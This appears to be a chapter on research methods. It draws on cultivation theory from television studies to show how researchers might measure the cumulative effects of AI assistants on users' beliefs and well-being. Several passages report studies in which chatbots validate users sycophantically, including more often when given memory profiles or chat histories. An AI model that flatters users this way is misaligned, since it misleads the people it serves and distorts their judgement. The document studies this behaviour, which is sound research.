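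In one question, researchers asked people whether their own chances of being involved in violence in any given week were about one in ten or about one in a hundred. One in ten is the *television answer*, because it is closer to life on screen. The *cultivation differential* is the percentage of heavy viewers who give the television answer minus the percentage of light viewers who do. Heavy viewers typically watched more than four hours a day and light viewers less than two. Among people with low incomes, 84% of both light and heavy viewers gave the television answer, so the differential was about zero. Among people with higher incomes, 62% of light viewers and close to 84% of heavy viewers gave it, so the differential approached 22 points.

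Both answer choices were too high. The highest crime figure that Gerbner and colleagues cite, from a survey of victims, is 3.3 per 100 people a year, or about one person in 1,600 in a given week. "Some kind of violence" could include scuffles that nobody would call a crime, but a person who chose one in a hundred may still have overestimated the danger considerably. The question can therefore show who overestimates more, but not who is accurate. The textbook chapter *Cultivation Theory* describes a question with one roughly accurate answer. About 12% of male characters on American television worked in law enforcement, compared with about 1% of employed men in real life, and respondents had to choose between 10% and 1% for the real figure.

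Estimates of this kind are *first-order beliefs*, beliefs about how common something is. *Second-order attitudes* are broader views a person might draw from them, for instance that strangers are dangerous. Gerbner and colleagues measured one such attitude with a three-item "Mean World Index", which asked whether most people would take advantage of you, whether you can't be too careful in dealing with people, and whether people mostly look out for themselves. No crime statistic can show that a second-order attitude is mistaken. Similarly, the woman could be wrong about how often her sister has visited their father, but no count of those visits can show that her opinion of her sister is mistaken.

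Gerbner's group counted total hours of viewing and mostly ignored which programmes people chose. They thought that all of television told much the same stories and that most people, as Gerbner later put it in *George Gerbner Series*, "watch not by the program but by the clock". They also did not expect viewers to change much from one year to the next. According to the encyclopedia entry *Audience Research*, cultivation researchers asked whether television promotes stability or shifts between generations, whereas earlier researchers had looked for immediate change in individuals. Repeating the same message might maintain a belief that would otherwise fade, as daily nudges do at the ceiling of the retention model.

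### What a correlation of 0.1 means

Heavy viewers give more answers that match the world as television portrays it, and the link is small but consistent. Michael Morgan and James Shanahan pooled two decades of research in 1997 and found an average correlation of 0.09. In 2021, they and Erik Hermann pooled 3,842 estimates from 406 samples and found 0.107. In *Cultivation and social media* (2023), the same three researchers found a correlation of 0.123 for social media, based on 460 estimates from 66 samples.

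A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other can predict. At a correlation of 0.1, viewing predicts 1% of the variation in belief. If both measures follow bell curves and researchers split people at the median into heavier and lighter viewers, about 53% of the heavier viewers will have above-average fear, compared with 47% of the lighter ones. The two groups differ by a *d* of about 0.16, slightly more than the effect of a single AI-written history summary in the experiment by Shu and colleagues. The comparison is limited because only Shu and colleagues assigned exposure at random.

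Confounding can easily produce a correlation of this size. Gerbner and colleagues report that the Mean World Index correlated at 0.12 with viewing and at −0.28 with education, so more educated people were less mistrustful. Suppose that education also correlates at −0.25 with viewing. Education alone would then produce a correlation of 0.07 (−0.28 × −0.25) between viewing and mistrust, more than half of the reported figure, even if television had no effect. A small correlation did remain in their data after they controlled for education and several other factors. But pooling thousands of estimates only makes the average more precise and can't remove a bias that they share.

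The 2021 analysis also found larger correlations in smaller samples. This often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although small studies can differ from large ones in other ways. Questionnaires also produced larger correlations than other methods of collecting data. Both patterns are reasons to suspect that the true correlation is below 0.1, though neither shows that it is zero.

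### Neighbourhoods, non-viewers and the British surveys

The psychologists Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald raised the first serious doubt about whether television made viewers afraid in 1979. Crime in dangerous neighbourhoods may make people fearful and also keep them indoors, where they watch more television. Doob and Macdonald surveyed residents of high-crime and low-crime areas in and around Toronto. Across the whole sample, people who watched more television were more afraid. Once they took neighbourhood crime into account, viewing no longer predicted fear overall, although a link remained in the high-crime part of the city.

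A year later the sociologist Michael Hughes reanalyzed data from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that Gerbner's group had used. The group had usually controlled for one factor at a time, comparing heavy and light viewers of the same age, then those with the same education, and so on. This allows confounding, because two people of the same age can still differ in education, income and working hours. Hughes controlled for many factors at once, and most of the links disappeared. Gerbner and colleagues conceded that the overall association between viewing and *anomie* "seems to disappear" under simultaneous controls. Anomie is a sense of alienation, which the survey measured with statements such as "the lot of the average man is getting worse".

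In 1980 Paul Hirsch, another sociologist, used the same survey to separate people who watched no television from light viewers, and "extreme" viewers, who watched eight hours or more a day, from other heavy viewers. If television makes people fearful and gloomy, non-viewers should be the least fearful and extreme viewers the most. On many questions, Hirsch found that non-viewers were more fearful or alienated than light viewers, and that extreme viewers were less so than other heavy viewers.

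People who own no television or never switch it on are unusual in many other ways, as a defender of cultivation research could point out, and both of Hirsch's extreme groups were small. But heavy viewers are unusual too, so if unmeasured differences can explain why non-viewers are gloomy, they can also explain why heavy viewers are. Cultivation researchers needed some reason to trust the comparison involving heavy viewers while dismissing the one involving non-viewers.

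The pattern mostly did not appear in Britain. Mallory Wober, a researcher at the country's commercial television regulator, reported in 1978 that heavy viewers felt no less secure than light viewers. In 1982 he and Barrie Gunter found some weak links, which vanished after they accounted for how far people felt in control of their own lives. One possible explanation is that British television was less violent, so even heavy viewers saw little violence. To test this, researchers would have to measure how much violence each country's programmes show and check whether the link is stronger where they show more. Adjusting for people's sense of control is also debatable, because years of violent television might reduce it, in which case the adjustment could hide a real effect.

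### A reply that could fit almost any result

Gerbner's group responded by adding two ideas to the theory. *Mainstreaming* means that heavy viewing draws different groups towards a common outlook, so a group that starts far from the television view moves more than one that already shares it. *Resonance* means that television has more influence on people whose own lives resemble what it shows. Residents of a violent area, for example, get what Gerbner and colleagues call a "double dose" of the message, from their surroundings and from television. Gerbner's group used resonance to explain the Toronto results. Doob and Macdonald had treated neighbourhood crime as the true cause of the link, whereas Gerbner's group saw it as a condition that strengthens television's effect.

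The group's figures on anomie show why mainstreaming seemed attractive. The table gives the correlation between viewing and alienation at three levels of education.

| | Less than high school | High school | Some college |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Eight controls at once | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Educated people were the least alienated, but the heavy viewers among them were closer to everyone else in this respect. The correlation between viewing and mistrust was positive among white respondents but slightly negative (−0.10) among non-white respondents, who were more mistrustful on average. An average over the whole population can hide opposite effects in different groups, so it was reasonable to look for them.

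The evidence for them is weaker than the table suggests. By the standard formula, chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 0.14 and 0.01 about 9 times in 100, and one as large as that between 0.14 and −0.03 about 4 times in 100. The researchers also split their samples by age, sex, race, income, education, newspaper reading and type of neighbourhood, and with so many subgroups a few striking contrasts are likely even if television has no effect. Selection could also explain the contrasts. A college graduate who watches more than four hours a day is more unusual than someone who left school early and watches as much, and may be ill, out of work or isolated. Such people would resemble less privileged groups in their outlook whatever was on television.

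Hirsch objected in 1981 that the two concepts together made the theory impossible to refute. If heavy viewers in every group give more television answers, the result counts as cultivation. It counts as mainstreaming if they do so only in groups that started with few such answers, or if they give fewer in a group that started with many. If the link appears mainly in a group that already had good reason to be afraid, it counts as resonance. For example, Gerbner and colleagues found no link between viewing and perceived danger among people with low incomes, and attributed this to mainstreaming. In the same report, they found that among low-income city residents, viewing had a correlation of 0.26 with an index of five questions about violence, and they attributed this to resonance. The city residents probably lived with more crime, which might explain the contrast, but the theory had not predicted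 which result would occur.

Researchers can test each concept separately if they commit to a prediction first. Mainstreaming implies that groups differ less among heavy viewers than among light viewers, and that they converge on the outlook researchers found when they coded the programmes. Resonance implies a stronger link between viewing and beliefs in places with more recorded crime, which researchers can look up without asking anyone about television. To test both at once, they would have to specify which groups should follow which pattern. Mainstreaming still has supporters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Cumulative Exposure* quotes the center's research director, Daniel Romer, who calls it "a most important feature of the theory" and thinks that cultivation researchers have yet to appreciate it fully.

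### How television might enter an answer, and what happened over decades

For years cultivation researchers could not explain how television influenced beliefs. Gerbner's group saw no need to, because it regarded cultivation as a process in society as a whole. In the 1990s the psychologist L. J. Shrum proposed a mechanism. People tend to estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Heavy viewers can quickly recall many scenes of crime and don't consider that most of them came from fiction. Shrum and his colleagues found that heavy viewers were faster to give answers that matched the world shown on television, as this account predicts. When the researchers reminded people of television before asking for estimates, or told them to think carefully, the differences between heavy and light viewers largely disappeared.

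These experiments make a causal role for television more plausible, because neighbourhood crime or education would not easily explain why a brief reminder removes the gap. But they also make the effect look shallower, at least for first-order beliefs. The influence may lie in how people put together an answer when asked, much as Hill and colleagues suspected with political advertising. Shrum thought that second-order attitudes form differently, during viewing. If AI researchers ask people how often they consult a chatbot before asking what they believe, they may weaken the difference they are trying to measure.

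Patrick Jamieson and Daniel Romer counted violent scenes in popular American dramas from 1972 to 2010 and compared the yearly changes with national polls, rather than comparing viewers with each other. When television became more violent, more people said they were afraid to walk alone at night, even after Jamieson and Romer accounted for the crime rate. People's views on whether crime was rising did not follow television in the same way. The result supports an effect on fear, but goes against the original idea that viewers mistake the television world for the real one. The study also had about forty yearly observations, and news coverage, policing and much else changed over the same period.

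### If nearly everyone is exposed

Such a study can detect an influence that Gerbner thought comparisons between light and heavy viewers would always understate. He and his colleagues argued that if nearly everyone lives partly in the world of television, "we cannot find unexposed (control) groups" who are otherwise like the viewers. Light viewers still see plenty of television, and they talk to heavy viewers, teach their children and vote for politicians who have watched it too. Comparing light and heavy viewers therefore measures only the effect of additional viewing.

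A made-up example with average mistrust scores on a seven-point scale shows the difficulty. Ignore confounding for the moment.

| | Without television | Light viewers | Heavy viewers | Gap between heavy and light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only heavy viewing has an effect | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| The first hour has most of the effect | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

In the second case, television raises mistrust by half a point in light viewers, and a survey of viewers would find the same gap as in the first case. If each extra hour of viewing had the same effect, researchers could extend the trend back to zero hours and estimate television's total effect. They can't do this when the first hour has the largest effect, or when light viewers pick up the message from other people.

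The argument is a good reason not to read a small gap as a small influence. But it doesn't support the second row over the first, and confounding could still make the gap look too large. If a researcher treats a wide gap as proof of influence and a narrow one as proof that the influence has reached everybody, no result could count against the theory. The claim needs other evidence, such as how people's beliefs change when television arrives, when the programmes change, or when viewers give it up for a time. In the survey data, Hirsch's non-viewers were the closest match to the first column of the table, and they were not the least fearful. They were too unusual a group for a firm conclusion, but the result doesn't support the claim.

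AI use is heading in the same direction. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month. As use spreads, people who avoid AI become fewer and less typical, like the households without a television in 1978. Light users are also exposed to some of the tendencies that popular models share. If every assistant describes historical strikes a little sympathetically, as GPT-4o did in the experiment by Shu and colleagues, comparing heavy and light users could miss most of the resulting change in opinion. The woman's sister may also be consulting an assistant about the quarrel, or hearing from friends who do.

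Gerbner's group could not have given half of the country a gentler version of network television, but AI researchers can give two groups of equally frequent users different models, one more sycophantic than the other. This comparison does not require people who have never used AI.

### The same programmes for everyone, different answers for each user

Cultivation research depended on a fairly uniform medium. *Cable and the role of program distribution in media cultivation* points out that much of it comes from a period when three American networks dominated television, before cable offered viewers specialised channels. Hours of viewing were a rough but usable measure of exposure because the networks showed much the same kinds of story. Hours of use are a less reliable measure for an AI assistant, because an hour might contain a recipe, a spreadsheet or the story of a family quarrel.

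In the television meta-analysis, total viewing correlated more strongly with beliefs than the viewing of particular genres did. For social media, Hermann and colleagues found the opposite, with higher correlations for specific types of content than for general use. The two analyses cover different studies and beliefs, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if time spent becomes a worse measure of dose as the content people see becomes less uniform. For AI, researchers will need to know what the assistant said as well as how long people spent with it. Even the time will be uncertain if they rely on users' own reports, as most television research did. Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, accordingly states the theory's central proposition as a prediction about viewers who "say they are exposed" to more television.

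A second difference is the direction of influence. Violent dramas should raise everyone's estimate of danger, so it makes sense to examine the average answer. Sycophancy pushes people towards whatever they already think, so the average may stay the same even though individual users have changed, as in Batista and Griffiths's model. The correlation between use and belief could then be zero, and the cultivation differential would not show the change.

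If sycophancy accumulates, heavy users who started with different views should end up further apart than light users who started with the same differences. Mainstreaming predicts that the heavy users will end up closer together. Both may happen at once, since an assistant can flatter each user and still give all of them the same slant on a historical event. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand which beliefs should converge and which should diverge. Otherwise AI researchers, like the television researchers, will have a pair of concepts that can explain any result. Even wider disagreement among heavy users would not prove that chatbots caused it, because people with extreme views may talk to chatbots more.

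Reverse causation is also harder to exclude with chatbots than with television. A frightened viewer might have watched more television, but that fear did not change what the networks broadcast. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user has just written, so a distressed person may both use it more and receive different answers. The amount and the content of the exposure may then both reflect how the person already felt.

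Television researchers' method of coding content carries over to AI assistants. Researchers can ask an assistant the same questions many times, record its typical answers, compare them with independent facts, and then ask users about the same matters. To study sycophancy, they would compare its replies to people on opposite sides of the same dispute. Television researchers also learned to state the expected "television answer" before looking at what viewers believed, a habit worth keeping.

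### Hirsch's objections and the users of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, from fictional heroes to friends and romantic partners. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the service. Participants rated their well-being on six items about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. They also reported how intensively they used the chatbots and their main reason for doing so, and 237 donated their chat histories.

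More intensive users reported higher well-being, by 0.27 points for each standard deviation of intensity. The 11.8% who named companionship as their main purpose reported lower well-being than the others, by 0.48 points. Zhang and colleagues call these coefficients standardised, but the intercepts in their models are around 4.6, so well-being appears to have stayed on its original seven-point scale. Companionship use was also associated with lower well-being when the researchers identified it from people's descriptions of their chatbots (−0.32) or from their chat histories (−0.27). Because the three measures agree, the result is less likely to come from the wording of one survey question. This agreement does not show that companionship use lowers well-being, and Zhang and colleagues say that confounding or reverse causation could explain the association.

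Hughes and Hirsch would have asked about the controls. The main models adjust for age, gender, relationship status, length of use and intensity all at once, but not for education, income or earlier mental health. A model that includes the size of people's social networks and leaves out intensity puts the gap for companionship at 0.22 points, less than half the main models' estimate, with a confidence interval that just touches zero. People with few friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and they also reported much lower well-being.

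It is unclear which estimate is better. Doob and Macdonald could safely control for crime in a Toronto neighbourhood because television cannot have caused it. But a chatbot might cause someone to see less of their friends, in which case adjusting for the number of friends removes part of the harm that researchers want to measure. If it does not, researchers who leave out the adjustment will attribute to the chatbot loneliness that came first. They cannot tell which is the case from a single survey, because it measures friends and chatbot use at the same time.

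Hirsch's question about non-viewers applies even more strongly here. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three chatbots, and about half had used it for over a year. The comparison therefore excluded non-users and anyone who had tried the service for a week and disliked it. If people tend to leave when it makes them feel worse, those who stay and use it intensively will look contented even if it benefits nobody. This could explain the positive link with intensity.

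The intensity scale is also a problem because only two of its seven items measure exposure, through the number of chatbots people use and the time they spend with them. The other five measure enthusiasm, such as whether people are proud to tell others about their use and would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. Cheerful people may express more enthusiasm without using chatbots more. Among the people who donated their chat histories, intensity had no significant link with well-being.

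The study's results also bear on Hirsch's worry about flexible theories. Lower well-being among companionship users seemed worse at higher intensity when the researchers relied on people's stated main purpose (an interaction of −0.31), but this pattern was absent when they used people's descriptions (0.01) and not significant in the chat histories (−0.13). The interaction with self-disclosure, the sharing of personal matters, was also significant only in the analysis of stated purpose. The claim that intense or confiding companionship is especially harmful therefore depends on a single measure, people's stated purpose.

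Zhang and colleagues also made a prediction that could fail, and it did. According to the *social compensation hypothesis*, people with few friends turn to chatbots to make up for what they lack. If this works, companionship use should be associated with better well-being, or at least less bad well-being, among isolated people. The researchers found that isolated people did seek companionship more often, but found no sign that it helped them more than others. Mainstreaming and resonance might have failed in the same way if Gerbner's group had said in advance which findings would contradict each idea.

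Zhang and colleagues followed up with 439 of their 1,182 participants about a year later. People who had used the chatbots more at the start did not have significantly lower well-being at the end, after adjusting for their initial well-being and later use. The researchers emphasise small indirect links of −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations, in which early use was associated with later use, and later use with lower well-being. But they measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, so lower well-being may have led people to use chatbots more, rather than the reverse.

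The association between intensive chatbot use and well-being also reversed. It was positive in the first study but negative in the follow-up, which adjusted for how participants had felt a year earlier. The reversal might reflect the better adjustment or who returned for the follow-up. Participants who used the chatbots intensively or felt well at the start were less likely to return, and the researchers' statistical correction for this can only partly account for differences they did not measure.

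This time the sample included non-users, because 108 of the 439 people had stopped. Zhang and colleagues scored them zero for intensity, companionship and self-disclosure, which places them at the bottom of the same straight line as the light users. Hirsch had found that television non-viewers did not fit such a line. Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they left these 108 people out, so the negative links do not depend on how they were scored. Comparing quitters directly with light users would still be informative, although people's reasons for quitting could affect the result.

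The follow-up attributes lower well-being to chatbots displacing human company. Heavier users reported spending less time with other people in person, and participants who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. But the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they could not distinguish a participant who had always spent most evenings alone from one who had stopped seeing friends because of the chatbot.

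## Measuring what the AI said and how much of it each user received

The survey of Character.AI users combined time spent and enthusiasm in a single score for intensity. To find out how much validation a person received, researchers have to measure the amount of use, the content of the conversations and the assistant's behaviour separately. Content matters because only some messages are *occasions for validation*, in which the user expresses a view or feeling, or describes an action, that the reply could affirm or question. "I told my sister not to bother coming" is one, unlike a request for a bread recipe. Researchers can then measure the assistant's behaviour as the share of these occasions on which it validates the user.

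Two invented users show why minutes of use are not enough.

| Over four weeks | Omar | Nina |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use | 560 | 140 |
| Main content | Spreadsheets and travel plans | A dispute with her flatmate |
| Occasions for validation | 5 | 40 |
| Validating replies | 4 | 30 |
| Share of occasions validated | 80% | 75% |

Omar spends 20 minutes a day with the assistant and Nina spends 5, and it validates him on a slightly larger share of occasions. But Nina receives 30 validating replies and Omar only 4, so a study that measured exposure in minutes would wrongly rank Omar above Nina. Both usage times are realistic. In the four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 27.65.

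The share of replies that validate the user is a better measure of the assistant's behavior than the number of such replies, which better reflects what the user received. That number also depends on how often Nina quarrels with her flatmate, so a month with more quarrels could increase both her exposure to validation and her distress. Neither figure measures sycophancy, which also depends on whether the user deserved the validation.

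### How badly people estimate their own use

The easiest way to measure exposure is to ask people about it. *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (Prior, 2009) tested this method using a large American election survey from 2000, which asked people on how many days in the past week they had watched the national network news. Prior converted the answers into a daily audience and compared it with estimates from the ratings company Nielsen, whose meters recorded viewing in about 5,000 households. For most of the year, the survey implied an audience of 85 to 110 million, while Nielsen's estimate was 30 to 35 million.

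People aged 18 to 34 overstated their viewing more than eightfold, and people over 55 about twofold. If everyone had overstated it threefold, the survey could still have distinguished heavy viewers from light ones. Instead, a 60-year-old who reported three days had probably watched more news than a 30-year-old who reported five. An apparent effect of the news on opinions could therefore be a difference between age groups. Prior's follow-up experiments, in *Improving Media Effects Research Through Better Measurement* (2009), suggest that people could not remember every occasion and relied on rules of thumb that made their estimates too high, rather than exaggerating to impress the interviewer.

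*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that had both self-reports and logs of digital media use, mostly on phones. The two correlated at 0.38. The average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons, while it was too high in 23 and too low in 23. Questionnaires about "problematic use" correlated with the logs at only 0.25. Logs have errors too, for example when they count an app running in the background as active use, but Parry and colleagues consider them more reliable than memory.

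The closest equivalent for AI compares the kinds of use people report with the kinds in their chat histories. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters to rank how often they used the assistant in eight roles, such as making a decision for them, interpreting someone's behaviour or laying out options. They then compared these rankings with the participants' chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages in all. Only 12 participants correctly named their most frequent role, while guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers.

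People were especially likely to overlook how often they asked the AI for a judgement, a decision or a finished text. When one of these roles was among a participant's three most common, the participant ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for roles in which the AI helps users think or revises their draft. Some of the mismatch may arise because participants' understanding of the roles differed from how the software labelled their messages. The comparison doesn't measure how well people estimate how many minutes they spend using the AI.

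Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, provide some evidence on how well people predict AI use. One group of participants said they would prefer to have AI help with 33% of a set of simple tasks. Another group, who had a chatbot available, used it for 47% of them. Because different people made the predictions and did the tasks, the result doesn't show how well anyone remembers their own use. But the predictions were too low, whereas Prior's news viewers overestimated how much they watched, so researchers can't apply a correction factor from television to AI use.

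### What a poor measure does to a correlation

Random error in a measure of exposure weakens its correlation with any outcome. Statisticians call this *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between measured and true exposure

If the true correlation between exposure and an outcome is 0.10, and measured exposure correlates at 0.4 with true exposure, the observed correlation will be 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04. Researchers need about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 4,900 for a correlation of 0.04, because dividing the correlation by 2.5 multiplies the required sample by about 2.5². Random error in the outcome measure would weaken the observed correlation further.

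If television viewers' reports were as inaccurate as reports of phone use, applying the formula in reverse would mean dividing cultivation research's pooled correlation of 0.107 by 0.38, which gives a true correlation of 0.28. This calculation also magnifies any confounding in the original figure, and it assumes that people's errors are random. Parry and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy depended on how much people used the medium, and one in which it depended on their well-being.

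Errors in reported use can create a correlation where none exists if they are related to the outcome. Suppose lonely and contented people both use an assistant for ten minutes a day, but the lonely ones report fifteen. A survey would then wrongly show that heavier users are lonelier.

### Getting hold of the conversations

In *data donation*, users download their own chat histories and share them with researchers. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 American undergraduates donated full exports of their accounts, including their messages, the model's replies and conversation times. These exports let researchers measure exposure from before the study began, which participants would struggle to reconstruct from memory.

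Cheng, Lam and colleagues designed a more private procedure:

1. Participants request a copy of their history from ChatGPT or Claude, which may take a day or more to arrive.
2. They load it into the researchers' web tool, which sends the messages to Google's Gemini model for labelling and does not store them.
3. The tool shows participants charts of their own use and creates a file of labels, times and totals, without any conversation text.
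4. Participants can inspect this file before they decide whether to send it to the researchers.

Few people get through all these steps. Of 932 who started the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 767 ChatGPT users were recontacted and 425 made a further donation. Those 425 had used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who did not donate again. This is somewhat reassuring about who donates, but all 767 came from an already selected group of established users, so they may differ from people who would never donate.

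A browser extension can record conversations as they happen and show the user questions soon afterwards. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people ran a Chrome extension on their personal computers for two weeks. It prompted them to reflect on a conversation with an AI after detecting one, and again when they later handled email on a related subject. Browser extensions miss conversations in phone apps, and people may write differently when they know that a researcher's software is running.

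AI companies have the most complete records of how people use their own products. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI showed some users an 11-question survey, matched their answers to their conversations through internal account identifiers, and ran automated classifiers on the text. This method doesn't require users to remember their use or send a file, but it still depends on who chooses to answer the survey. More seriously, outside researchers need the company's cooperation to check the results, and the company has a commercial interest in what the results show.

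Companies can also study conversations in bulk. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic used AI to summarise patterns across a million Claude conversations without human reviewers reading the raw text. Such summaries show what people discuss with an assistant, but researchers who study cumulative effects also need to follow the same users over time.

### How a language model labels validation

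Reading 140,000 messages would take a team months, so researchers have a language model label them. They write a definition of validation, with examples of replies that do and don't meet it, and give these to the model along with each user message and its reply. The model labels whether the message was an occasion for validation and, if so, whether the reply validated the user. To check the labels, human coders independently label a sample of the same exchanges.

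*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used a simple version of this method. The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, chose ten everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum used in the *Science* study of sycophantic AI, again cases in which the community had blamed the poster. They had chatbots respond to them, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each response suggested that the user had done anything wrong, and counted the responses that didn't as sycophantic. In a sample of 300 responses, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human coders 81.5% of the time.

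The Reddit verdicts made it possible to treat a lack of criticism as sycophancy. A donated chat history has no such verdicts, so the same labels would show how often an assistant validated its user but not how often validation was warranted.

An agreement rate of 81.5% still leaves considerable error. If the labelling model is equally likely to mislabel validating and non-validating responses, an assistant that validates 80% of the time will appear to do so 69% of the time, and one that validates 40% of the time will appear to do so 44% of the time. A real difference of 40 percentage points would appear as 25.

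Raw agreement can also look high because one label is very common. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Cheng, Lam and colleagues had two human experts label 219 messages by role and compared the results with Gemini's labels. Gemini agreed with the two experts (kappa of 0.67 and 0.71) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.67).

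Agreement was lower than this overall figure for one type of request. Gemini classified 30 of the messages as requests to interpret a situation or a person, but one expert agreed on only 9 of them and the other on 14. These requests also grew most sharply in the donated histories. The growth may be real, since a constant error rate would not by itself produce a rising trend. But if people changed how they wrote to chatbots over those years, the error rate may have changed too.

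Labelling errors are most damaging when they differ between groups of users. Suppose a model mislabels ordinary sympathy as validation, and lonely people write more messages that call for sympathy. The labels will then overstate lonely people's exposure to validation and create a false link between validation and loneliness. Researchers can look for this by checking the labels separately for lonely and contented users. They should also use the same version of the labelling model throughout a study, so that a change in the labelling isn't mistaken for a change in the assistant.

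### Joining the content to the person

*Linkage analysis* combines coded content with each survey respondent's exposure to it. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) used it in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* to study whether news coverage shaped Dutch people's views of ChatGPT. They collected 2,056 articles from January to October 2023, and a language model classified each sentence about ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. On 100 sentences, its labels agreed fairly well with a human coder's, scoring 0.78 on a scale similar to kappa. Each article received a sentiment score between −1 (every sentence about ChatGPT was negative) and 1 (every one was positive).

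The researchers also had a panel study in which people reported how many days a week they read each news outlet. They calculated each person's exposure to positive or negative coverage as

exposure = sum over outlets of (days per week × number of articles × average sentiment)

Suppose a critical newspaper publishes 20 articles with an average sentiment of −0.2, and a favourable one publishes 10 with an average of +0.3. Someone who reads the critical paper five days a week and the favourable one once a week has an exposure of 5 × 20 × (−0.2) + 1 × 10 × 0.3 = −17. Someone with the opposite habits has an exposure of +11. Dubèl and colleagues used articles from the four weeks before each survey wave, so that the exposure came before the answers.

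People exposed to more coverage were more likely to hear of ChatGPT. The researchers' model predicts that 45% of people with exposure one standard deviation below average would hear of it, compared with 54% of people one standard deviation above. But the tone of the coverage did not significantly predict whether people expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse. Tone may have had little influence, but the measure was also crude. Respondents estimated their own reading, the analysis used only their first-wave estimates, and the researchers did not know which articles each respondent had read.

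Chat histories would remove much of this guesswork. Researchers could count the validating replies each person received in the four weeks before a survey and compare the count with the person's answers. If they have only self-reports, they can adapt the Dutch formula by multiplying the number of personal conversations someone has with each assistant by that assistant's validation rate in a standard test. But this assumes that an assistant validates all its users at the same rate.

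### Why the dose changes over time

An assistant that stores information about its users may respond to them differently. Jain and colleagues tested this with 38 American students, who used a chatbot on the researchers' website for two weeks instead of their usual assistants. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini, and students sent it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models the ten Reddit conflicts alone, with one student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile extracted from that history.

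The table shows how often each model failed to suggest any wrongdoing when it had no history, and how many percentage points the history or profile added.

| Model | No history | With full history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

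The largest increases came with memory profiles. But when the researchers supplied a profile, they also told the models to personalise their answers, and this instruction may have mattered more than the profile itself. Unrelated conversations containing nothing about the user also made three of the models 5 to 15 points more sycophantic, so part of the effect may come from putting any long text before the question. In a separate test on political topics, two models' explanations matched users' views more closely only when the models could infer those views from the history.

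Jain and colleagues compared responses with and without a history after the two weeks had ended. They did not measure how sycophancy changed from day to day, although Penn State's press release, *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, makes the study sound like evidence of a gradual change. The students had talked to only one of the five models. The models also date from 2025, and the newest, GPT 5.1, showed no significant change. Researchers should therefore test the assistant their participants use, with its memory switched on, because a test on a new account could badly misjudge the dose a long-standing user receives.

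Users' behaviour also changes over time. In the histories that Cheng, Lam and colleagues analysed, the number of messages a person sent roughly doubled each year, and people discussing personal matters increasingly asked for judgements and decisions. A measurement from the first month of a long study may therefore be a poor estimate for the twelfth.

Companies also update models without telling users, so someone who uses an assistant the same way in March and June may receive different amounts of validation. Researchers can detect such changes by sending the assistant the same test prompts every week. They could avoid much of the problem by steering a model to control how much validation it gives, but when they study ordinary use, they have to keep measuring that amount.

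Many people also use more than one assistant. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), 33 of the 36 people interviewed used ChatGPT, 10 used Gemini, 6 used Claude and 15 used others, with some overlap. A history from one service will understate such a person's exposure. If someone moves from ChatGPT to Claude, they will appear from the ChatGPT log to have stopped using AI, and a researcher might mistake the following weeks for a washout. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, researchers asked participants which other chatbots they used but collected only their ChatGPT histories.

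### The cost to privacy

Chat histories can reveal a lot even after researchers remove names. They also contain information about people who never agreed to take part. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister donated her chat history, researchers would receive months of detail about the sister's behaviour and their father's health.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues limited this risk by storing only labels and totals, although they still sent the messages to Google's model, as they told participants beforehand. Without the text, nobody can later check the labels against the donated messages or look for a behaviour that the researchers had not thought of. Jain and colleagues kept the conversations from their two-week study but let students delete any exchange. Only 6 of the 38 did so, removing 14 queries in total. However, the students knew from the start that researchers were collecting their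 messages, so they may have discussed sensitive matters elsewhere.

Privacy concerns can also bias the results. People with the most sensitive conversations may be the least willing to donate them, and they may also have received the most validation.

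## Measuring change in beliefs and relationships

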